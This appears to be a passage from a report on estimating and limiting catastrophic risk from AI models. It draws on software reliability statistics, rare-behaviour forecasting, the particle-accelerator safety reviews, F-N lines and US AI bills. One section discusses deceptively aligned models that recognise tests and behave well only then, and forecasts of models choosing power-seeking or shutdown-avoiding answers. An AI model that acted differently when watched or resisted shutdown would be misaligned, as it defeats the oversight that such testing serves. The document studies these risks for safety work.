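To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in a million per use, the developer needs about three million runs without a failure. For 99% confidence, it needs 4.6 million. A single failure in the three million runs raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 630,000.

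Claims about catastrophic harm usually have to be far stricter than this. If people have a billion conversations with a model each year, the example limit of 1 in 10 million per year from Buhl and colleagues equals 1 in 10 quadrillion per conversation. Showing that by testing alone would take 30 quadrillion conversations, or 30 million years of normal use.

Computer scientists faced this problem when software took over the controls of aircraft and had to meet aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, did not think this limit excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft at that rate would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. They were concerned that nobody could show that the software met the limit.

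They treated testing as a way of updating a belief about the failure rate. For an observer who starts with no opinion and sees the software run for t₀ hours without failing, they derive:

Chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After software has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will survive another 1,000. An even chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion-hour test. An observer can start with a more favourable opinion of the software, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. In a simple model, an observer who initially gives the software an even chance of lasting b hours will, after t₀ hours of testing without failure, give it an even chance of lasting another b + t₀. To reach a million hours with a 1,000-hour test, the observer must have started with a b of 999,000.

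Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence for such a strong opinion and found that each kind has limits. If a company's last ten products all met the requirement and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is only 11/12. Having separate teams write two versions of a program helps less than hoped, because both versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining all this evidence supports a stronger claim, but in their view it still does not justify claiming a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours.

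Fixing the failures that tests reveal also brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one military-style command system, the average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th and 130th failures, but total testing had to grow almost twelvefold. A fix can introduce a new fault, so a developer who retrains a model after a failure can't simply add the failure-free runs from before the retraining to those from after it.

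In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their main conclusion but denied having set a universal limit such as 1 in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but they thought the weak point was now often the test equipment, including the check that decides whether a run has failed. For a language model, that check is usually a human grader or another model. If it catches only a fraction d of the failures, the bound after n clean runs becomes 3 ÷ (d × n). With a grader that catches one failure in ten, three million clean runs support a claim of only 1 in 100,000.

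### Models that recognise a test

The 3 ÷ n rule also assumes that the tests represent real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same program can be much less reliable at one site than at another. An AI model might also detect that it is being tested. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 essay from the Alignment Research Center, calls a system "deceptively aligned" if it is malign but pretends to be harmless during training so that it can cause harm later.

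Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction f of real uses, recognises a test with probability r, and always behaves well when it does. Its failure rate in tests is then only f × (1 − r), so n clean tests give a much weaker bound on real use:

f ≤ 3 ÷ (n × (1 − r)).

If the model recognises 99.9% of tests, three million clean runs show only that it misbehaves in no more than 1 in 1,000 real uses. If it recognises all of them, the runs show nothing about how often it misbehaves in real use. More tests of the same kind can't show what share the model recognises, because a harmful model that recognises every test gets the same perfect score as a harmless one. The developer needs separate evidence, for example from monitoring real use or from tests that the model can't distinguish from real use.

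### Extrapolating from the worst observed behaviour

A test that records only pass or fail can miss rare failures. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 and complies once, a single try will almost certainly record a pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how likely each request is to produce the unwanted behaviour, its "elicitation probability". They used the highest values in a small test to predict the highest value among many more requests. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, whose models they studied.

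Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. The statistical theory of extremes suggests that for large n it often follows a simple curve:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k).

The analyst estimates C and k from the ten highest values in the test and extends the curve to larger n. In an invented example, the top 1 in 100 requests have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 1 in 10,000. Between those two points −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and under the formula it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in n. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 requests is therefore about 1 in 60. If the second measurement had been 1 in 50,000, a fifth as large, the forecast would have been about 1 in 760, a thirteenth as large.

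In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues fitted the curve using 100 to 1,000 of these requests and predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared this method, which fits only the highest test values, with a simpler one that transforms all the test values and fits a bell curve to them.

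| Forecast | Average error, curve through the highest values | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one bad output, from 1,000 test requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but the errors varied widely, and 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten. Of the misuse forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were that close. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, which is a good reason for a safety case to prefer the method.

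The third row matters because a deployment can be dangerous even if no single request is. If a million requests each have a 1 in a million chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Jones and colleagues also looked at behaviour without an attacker. They gave a model up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved, for example, gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of how many sets of instructions would lead the model to choose that answer were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell curve.

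These results are encouraging within the range Jones and colleagues tested, at most three orders of magnitude. They think the method should extend to billions of requests with only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 requests to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked whether the curve keeps its shape that far out. In most of the misuse experiments, the "behaviour" was one particular sentence or keyword, because its probability is easy to compute. In a smaller experiment with freely written answers, the method was right three-quarters of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

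The test requests and the later ones also came from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, and Jones and colleagues did not study that. They also did not give an uncertainty range for each forecast. A developer could use the method to estimate how often a safeguard will fail in the first months after release. To estimate the probability of mass death, the developer would also need the probability of the other steps in the scenario, such as whether the person who got the instructions could follow them.

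### Estimating the tail without finding a failure

Extrapolation works only if testing reveals some trace of the behaviour. If a model misbehaves only on a very specific kind of input that nobody has tried, all the measured probabilities may be close to zero. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the chance of catastrophe from the model's internal workings, without finding an input that causes one.

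Its essay gives the example of an action that is catastrophic only if 20 internal features of the model are active at once. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the chance that all 20 are active is 0.01^20, or 1 in 10^40. No tester would ever see that happen, but an analyst who understood the features could calculate the probability. The weak point is the assumption of independence. If some unusual input switches on all 20 features together and turns up once in a million uses, the true probability is about 1 in a million. WASH-1400 had the same problem when it modeled three control rods as failing independently.

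The Center hopes to follow the whole range of possible inputs through the network, layer by layer, to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output. Even a rough estimate could be useful, because a deceptive model would occasionally mistake a test for real use. Its chance of doing something catastrophic during testing should therefore be far higher than an honest model's, though still too low to observe. The plan also needs a detector for catastrophic actions, and the Center admits that it doesn't yet know how to build one with the properties it wants.

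Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested early versions of the idea at the Center. They tried to estimate how often each of three very small language models would output a particular token (a word or piece of a word) next. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight categories. They then selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

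Two of the methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce a given token and then weights each hit to correct for the search. If an input turns up once in 10 million random draws but once in 10 under the altered search, each hit counts as one-millionth of a hit. The main alternative, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the network's internal values into two parts and treats them as independent. Every first part can then be paired with every second part, so 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion artificial samples, and the method doesn't need to find a real input that produces the token.

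Importance sampling performed best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. An even simpler extrapolation was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. Wu and Hilton still think methods that don't search for inputs are promising, because searching must sometimes fail. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate.

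The most recent work on the same problem is *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Parulekar and Liu (2026) of Johns Hopkins University. They point out that importance sampling often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens and estimates zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities, which a developer with a real system would not have. Parulekar and Liu also find that quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate rare events because its two parts are not really independent.

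Their own method, a form of multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of the simulated internal states pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on for six thresholds, the estimated probability is 1 in a million. At each stage the computer discards the states that fell short and makes varied copies of the rest. The estimate still depends on how well the analyst has modelled the normal range of internal states.

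Which method is best depends on how heavily the evaluator penalises an estimate that is too low. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with this formula:

Penalty = p ÷ q − ln(p ÷ q) − 1.

Parulekar and Liu found that quadratic logit decomposition could beat their method under scoring that penalises underestimates more heavily, such as a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It could do so because it tends to overestimate. When they penalised both errors about equally, their method did better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. There is good reason to penalise underestimates more heavily in a safety case, but an estimate that is safe only because of an unexplained bias may not be safe on another model.

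All these experiments concern single tokens from tiny models. The catastrophes in a safety case would involve long sequences of actions by models many thousands of times larger, so a developer can't yet use these methods to support a numerical estimate of the risk of such a catastrophe.

### The particle-accelerator reviews

Some catastrophes can't be studied by testing, because we could not recover from even one failure. The best-documented case is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which began operating at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical "strange" matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two review groups, led by Wit Busza and Arnon Dar, also looked for evidence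 that relied less on theory.

Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. If those collisions made dangerous strangelets, they should have destroyed the Moon by now, and stars should explode more often than they do. The groups used the Moon's survival and the observed rate of supernovae to calculate upper bounds on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years. The last column shows each bound multiplied by the world population at the time, about 6 billion.

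| Review and assumptions | Upper bound on the chance of catastrophe | Upper bound on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Busza, least cautious | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Busza, more cautious | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Busza, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Dar, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Dar, very slow destruction | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

The physicist Kent (2003) did this multiplication in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Dar's group had called its bounds safe and stringent and wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but a bound of 1 in 50 million per decade is consistent with a high chance of destroying the Earth in that time. The first version of Busza's paper gave figures ten times higher than those in the table and described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism,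 his group removed such remarks and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable.

Kent's figure of 120 deaths was an upper bound on the expected toll from RHIC. It was the highest figure that the evidence left open, and the true risk could be zero. He argued that a bound can reassure people on its own only if they would go ahead knowing that the risk was that high. He thought it clear that the American government would not have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the panel for the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But that objection would apply to any calculation of expected loss, and he would have needed another way to show that 1 in 50 million was small enough.

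The bounds also rested on assumptions. If strangelets lasted longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, those made at RHIC could still destroy the Earth, while almost none of those made in space would survive long enough to have a visible effect. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk (2016)*, a legal review, credits Kent with raising this possibility in a separate paper. It also stresses that the faults in the safety analyses don't imply RHIC was dangerous. Busza's group came to rely on the theoretical arguments, which it considered sufficient, so a reader who agrees has to decide how much to trust the theory.

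### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way to include that doubt in the probability. An argument that gives a risk of 1 in a billion gives it on the condition that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the total risk is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk of catastrophe would then be 1 in 1,000:

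P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The total probability is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the argument's figure of 1 in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so lowering the calculated figure to 1 in a trillion would make almost no difference to the total. With 6.5 billion people alive, expected deaths rise from 6.5 to about 6,500.

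Ord and colleagues think the chance of a flaw is, if anything, higher than 1 in 1,000. They cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in the leading journals. Dar's analysis took about 30 steps to reach its bound. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

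Errors can arise in the underlying theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the arithmetic. The designers of an American nuclear test in 1954 relied on correct theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15.

The RHIC reviews also had a flaw. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and still got a bound below 1 in a trillion per year. The reviews' conclusion therefore held, but the collider had already been running for five years before the flaw was corrected.

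An obvious objection is that the two extra inputs are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk, if the argument gives 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |

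Ord and colleagues agree that both inputs are very hard to estimate, especially the second, but argue that leaving them out is also a guess. Reporting 1 in a billion as the total risk amounts to guessing that the argument is infallible, or that the risk is just as small if it is wrong. They add that their own argument could be mistaken. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the original figure should stand, the total is 0.9 × 1 in a billion + 0.1 × 1 in a million, or about 1 in 10 million. The correction is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because when an argument puts the risk close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

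The reply gives a convincing reason to distrust 1 in a billion, but less support for 1 in a million. A flaw in an argument isn't evidence of danger. An arithmetic error by Dar's group, for example, would not make strangelets any more likely to exist. "Risk if flawed" should therefore be the probability that a well-informed person would give without the argument, and nobody has a good way to choose that probability for a strangelet disaster.

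For an AI system, the risk if the safety argument is wrong may be easier to estimate. Suppose the argument is that a model can't help anyone make a pathogen. If that is wrong, the risk is roughly that of a model that can help, and an analyst can build scenarios for such a model. Suppose also that the developer admits a 1 in 100 chance that its argument is flawed. To meet the example limit of 1 in 10 million a year, it must show that the risk would be below 1 in 100,000 a year even if the argument is flawed. Reviewers may find that easier to judge than the original claim.

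A second argument reduces the total risk if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons not to fear black holes from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth long ago. If they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be 1 in a million. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared error would raise that to about 1 in 1,000. Kent warned of such overlap at RHIC, where the bounds from cosmic rays partly relied on the same theory as the other arguments.

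### Signs of an unsupported figure

A reviewer can begin by comparing the claim with the number of tests. If a developer claims a risk of 1 in 10 million per use after 50,000 clean tests, the tests support only about 1 in 17,000. The safety case should state what accounts for the remaining factor of 600. The reviewer can also ask whether the developer changed the model after the tests and what share of planted failures the grader caught.

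Very small probability estimates often come from multiplying many moderate probabilities. Fouchier calculated his estimate of one laboratory escape every 33 billion years this way. The reviewer should look for a single event that could raise several of these probabilities at once. If the safety case does not discuss such an event, its author has probably assumed that the probabilities are independent without checking.

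Another warning sign is an estimated probability far lower than any plausible chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* reports that Mangano spoke of less than 1 in 10^40 at a conference. The theory may imply a figure that low, but nobody could be that sure the theory is correct.

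If an analyst extends a curve by six orders of magnitude to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, the reviewer should ask how far the same method has extrapolated accurately before. The reviewer should also compare the method's predictions for smaller, more frequent harms with actual counts. If those predictions are wrong, there is little reason to trust the method's estimates for catastrophes.

Some probability estimates have no calculation behind them. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance had been more than three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Kent found that the technical report gives good reasons to think ignition impossible but contains no probability.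 Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent he thought Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head".

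## Comparing the result with a limit on acceptable risk

After defending its risk estimate, a developer still has to show that the risk is low enough by comparing the estimate with an acceptance limit, the level of risk above which a regulator or the developer itself judges an activity unacceptable. The estimate and the limit have to be in the same form. A developer can't tell from an expected loss of 2 deaths a year whether a system meets a limit on the chance of 1,000 deaths, because many different exceedance curves have that average.

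### Four kinds of limit

| What the limit applies to | Example | What the safety case must report |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk | No member of the public faces more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year | The yearly chance that the most exposed person dies |
| Expected deaths | No more than 0.1 deaths a year on average | The expected loss |
| The chance of exceeding a size | An accident that kills 50 or more is no likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year | One point on the exceedance curve |
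| The whole curve | The chance of N or more deaths stays below a stated line for every N | The complete exceedance curve |

Limits on individual risk suit hazards that expose few people. If each of the 20,000 people near the chlorine plant has a 1 in a million chance of dying in an accident each year, the plant causes 0.02 expected deaths a year. An AI model that exposed all 8 billion people to the same individual risk would cause 8,000 expected deaths a year. Individual risk is also the same whether 8,000 people die separately every year or there is a 1 in a million chance each year that everyone dies at once, so a limit on it can't distinguish the two cases.

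Systems A and B have the same expected number of deaths, so any cap on that number would pass both or fail both. The limit of 1 in 5,000 on the chance of 50 or more deaths rules out A, whose chance is 1 in 1,000, but allows B, whose chance is 1 in 53,000.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British regulators sort risks into three regions. They normally treat a risk above an upper limit as unacceptable whatever its benefits, and they treat one below a much lower limit as broadly acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the upper limit for a member of the public near a nuclear plant as a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and the lower limit as 1 in a million. Between the two limits, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

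The rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A collapsing mine roadway had killed a miner, and his widow sued his employer, which argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in its mines. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh each risk against the cost of removing it, and may leave the risk in place only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

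To apply the rule, an analyst needs the expected deaths with and without each possible safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs £5 million a year and reduces expected deaths from 0.5 to 0.2 a year. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £600,000 a year and the cost is about eight times as much. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has no fixed formula for gross disproportion, but it mentions factors of up to 10 for high risks to the public in its guidance. The operator would have to install this safeguard if the factor were 10, but not if it were 3.

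On the same figures, the developer of system B would have to pay up to £38 million a year to eliminate its 100,000-death accident, which accounts for 1.9 expected deaths. The developer of A would have to pay up to £20 million to eliminate its 1,000-death accident.

ALARP requires an operator that has already met the upper limit to reduce risk further where reasonably practicable, which a fixed limit doesn't. But the result depends on which safeguards the operator considers. A developer that lists only better filters may conclude that nothing more is practicable, when it could have delayed the release or restricted it to vetted users. A reviewer should therefore ask for the rejected options and their costs.

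The HSE also has a criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It based the figure on the risk that society had been prepared to tolerate from the refineries and gas stores at Canvey Island, on the Thames. That precedent is a reasonable starting point, but it comes from one place and so gives little reason to use the same figure elsewhere.

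### A line across the whole curve

The HSE's criterion covers one size of accident. An F-N line extends the idea to every size. F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, so an F-N curve is an exceedance curve with frequencies in place of probabilities, and for rare accidents the two are almost equal. The line is the highest frequency allowed at each N. A common choice passes through the HSE's point and cuts the allowed frequency by a factor of ten for every tenfold increase in deaths:

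F(N) = 0.01 ÷ N per year.

| Deaths | Highest frequency allowed | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 | about 1 in 100 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 53,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 53,000 |
| 100,000 or more | 1 in 10 million | none | about 1 in 53,000 |

B meets the limit at 50 deaths but exceeds it by a factor of 10 at 10 deaths and 190 at 100,000 deaths. A exceeds the limit by a factor of about 100 at both 10 and 1,000 deaths.

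Other places have drawn the line differently. The Dutch reference line for hazardous plants is 0.001 ÷ N², which cuts the allowed frequency by a factor of 100 for every tenfold increase in deaths. At 100 deaths it allows 1 in 10 million a year, a thousandth of the frequency allowed by the line through the HSE's point. Hong Kong's guidelines add a vertical cut-off at 1,000 deaths, beyond which any frequency is unacceptable. The cut-off limits the worst case, so it has the same weakness as worst-case reporting, because an analyst can nearly always imagine a way for a hazard to kill 1,001 people.

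### Evans and Verlander's objection

Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997) that such lines lead to unreasonable decisions. The problem is easy to see with the line 0.01 ÷ N. Suppose one activity follows the line exactly, from 1 death up to a million. It never exceeds the limit, so it passes. Adding up F(N) over every N gives its expected deaths:

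0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.14 deaths a year.

A second activity has only one possible accident, which kills 100 people and happens once in 5,000 years. The line allows accidents that kill 100 or more people at most once in 10,000 years, so this activity fails. Its expected loss is 100 ÷ 5,000 = 0.02 deaths a year, about one seventh of the first activity's. It also can't kill more than 100 people, while the first can kill a million.

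Aversion to large disasters can't explain this result. If the badness of an accident grows as the number of deaths to the power of 1.5, the first activity is about 150 times as bad as the second, so someone who especially fears disasters should object to the line even more strongly. The fault lies in the test, which depends on the single point where a curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it. Evans and Verlander compare this with deciding by the worst case. They recommend that regulators who want to give disasters extra weight do so in a utility function and judge by its expected value.

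The test can also produce different results before and after a coin toss. A planner might have two designs for a plant, one with a 1 in 6,000 yearly chance of killing 100 people and the other with a 1 in 600,000 chance of killing 10,000. Both exceed the line. If the planner chooses between them by tossing a coin, the yearly chance of 100 or more deaths is about 1 in 12,000 and the chance of 10,000 deaths is 1 in 1.2 million, both below the line. The regulator could therefore approve the coin toss but would reject either design once the coin had landed.

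Splitting an activity can have the same effect. If the operator of the 100-death activity divides it between two companies, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of the accident, both now pass, and the public faces the same risk as before.

### The defence of F-N lines

Supporters of F-N lines can reply that a limit doesn't have to rank activities. A government may reasonably decide that it won't accept a 100-death accident more often than once in 10,000 years, whatever the average, because each such accident overwhelms local hospitals and damages trust in the regulator. The line sets one such rule for each size of accident. Only the second activity breaks one of these rules, and comparing the two activities' averages doesn't show that any of the rules is wrong.

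The line can also be defended on practical grounds. Each tenfold range of deaths along it contributes about 0.023 expected deaths a year, so an activity reaches 0.14 only if it uses the full allowance in all six ranges. Few industrial sites could do so. The chlorine plant can't kill more than 20,000 people, and most plants have a much lower maximum. The line also shows the operator which accidents need attention, whereas an expected loss that is too high does not.

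This second defence is weaker for AI. A general-purpose model could contribute to harms of every size, from one person following bad medical advice to a pandemic, so its curve might well run close to the line for most of its length. The F-N line still seems useful as a first check in a safety case, but a regulator should combine it with a cap on expected deaths, which the first activity would exceed. The regulator should not use the F-N line to choose between two designs.

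Neither limit works until the regulator decides what it applies to. The HSE's criterion covers a single site, so with 1,000 sites all at the limit, Britain could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths every five years on average. For AI, the regulator could start with a limit for all frontier models together and divide it among them. If a country would accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a 1,000-death accident from 50 models combined, each model's limit would be 1 in 500,000. The total risk would then stay within the country's limit even if the models shared flaws, provided that no such accident required several models to fail together.

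### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

In June 2024, when Koessler and colleagues published their paper, AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the probability and severity of harm they would accept. Companies that had set limits used capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before the developer has to add safeguards. A month earlier, 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the commitment let them define the thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways.

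Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold is a better foundation than a capability threshold, because a capability matters only because of the harm it could lead to. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it has just measured is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a strict limit gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

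To illustrate how a risk limit converts into a capability threshold, suppose a developer allows its AI model to add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance that somebody releases a deadly engineered pathogen. Its risk model assumes that 50 people a year would try, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of success without AI, so the baseline is 1 in 200,000. Adding the permitted increase gives 1.5 in 100,000, or 3 in 10 million per attempt. The capability threshold is therefore the point at which the AI model's help triples an attacker's chance of success, and the developer can look for that level of help in trials with volunteers.

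If the risk model assumed 500 attackers instead of 50, the same limit would allow only a 20% increase in each attacker's chance, which a trial would be much less likely to detect. A capability threshold is easier to test than a risk threshold, but it is no more reliable than the risk model behind it. A safety case that uses a capability threshold should therefore state the risk limit and assumptions it was derived from. Without these, a reviewer can check whether the tested model stayed below the threshold, but not whether the threshold was low enough.

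Developers have mostly adopted the second half of this advice. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also asks developers to decide in advance which risks they will accept. But the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) opens by saying it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how anyone should set them. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan take nuclear energy and aviation as models. Those industries can check their estimates against decades of operating records, which AI developers lack.

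Developers still disagree about whether they can estimate the probabilities. New York City's council questioned four of them in October 2026, according to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026). Alice Friend of Google testified that the scientific basis for assigning precise probabilities to some catastrophic risks is not rigorous enough. Logan Graham of Anthropic said his company had worked on quantifying risk for four years and publishes its judgements of how likely some threats are, though he called the process complex.

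Friend's statement is a good reason to distrust a single figure, but an upper bound below the limit is enough to show that a developer meets it. A developer that can't defend any upper bound can't claim to meet a probability limit and has to rely on a different argument.

### Severity in numbers, probability in words

American legislators have defined catastrophic harm from AI quite precisely, but they have described its probability only in words.

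| Law or draft | Severity | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" | The developer assesses the risk and publishes its approach |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | "Unreasonable" | The developer may not release the model |
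| Federal House draft (June 2026) | More than 50 people killed or injured, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | The developer publishes the thresholds it uses |
| Anthropic's federal draft (October 2026) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable and near-term | The government can ask a judge to halt the model |

SB 53 does not set a limit on acceptable risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers a large developer must assess and write about, and the developer chooses its own thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, explains that California wanted to gather evidence for later policy, so it trusted companies to design their own risk management and gave public bodies ways to check their claims. The House draft takes a similar approach, according to Roll Call.

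New York's legislature first went further and banned releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments dropped that ban and brought the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, close to California's wording. A developer in either state can therefore comply without showing that the probability of catastrophe is below any particular figure.

The word "material" is vague here, so a developer could honestly decide that the risks from systems A and B are both material, that only A's is, or that neither is. The definition also covers everything from 51 serious injuries to the end of humanity, and a probability that seems too small to matter for the injuries might be alarming for the end of humanity.

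Courts could fill this gap. In American securities law, a company deciding whether an uncertain event is material has to weigh its probability against its magnitude, a test the Supreme Court endorsed in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). If a court read SB 53 the same way, a worse outcome would count as material at a lower probability, much as the frequency allowed by an F-N line falls as the number of deaths rises. But developers would learn the threshold only after someone had sued.

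The wording matters more in Anthropic's draft, because it would decide whether the government could stop a model. Baker Botts describes the trigger as a foreseeable, near-term risk. The Business Times, relaying a Politico report in *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, says the model must "imminently risk" the harm. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes human control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department.

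Words such as "near-term" and "imminent" describe when a harm might happen, not how likely it is. A model with a steady 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of causing one in any given month. A judge might well decide in January that the harm is not imminent, and would have no more reason to call it imminent in any later month. Yet a risk of 1% a year is 50 times the HSE's limit for a 50-death accident. The policy paper behind the draft had a broader test, which The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quotes as a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". That phrase would cover a steady risk, although it sets no numerical limit either.

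One reason to keep numerical limits out of a statute is that they are hard to correct once fixed in law. Another is that a developer threatened with a ban has every incentive to produce an estimate just below the limit. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the HSE's figure of 1 in 5,000 appears only in its guidance. American legislators could similarly require a regulator to publish and revise a probability for each level of severity, so that developers would know what their safety cases had to show.

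### Who sets the limit

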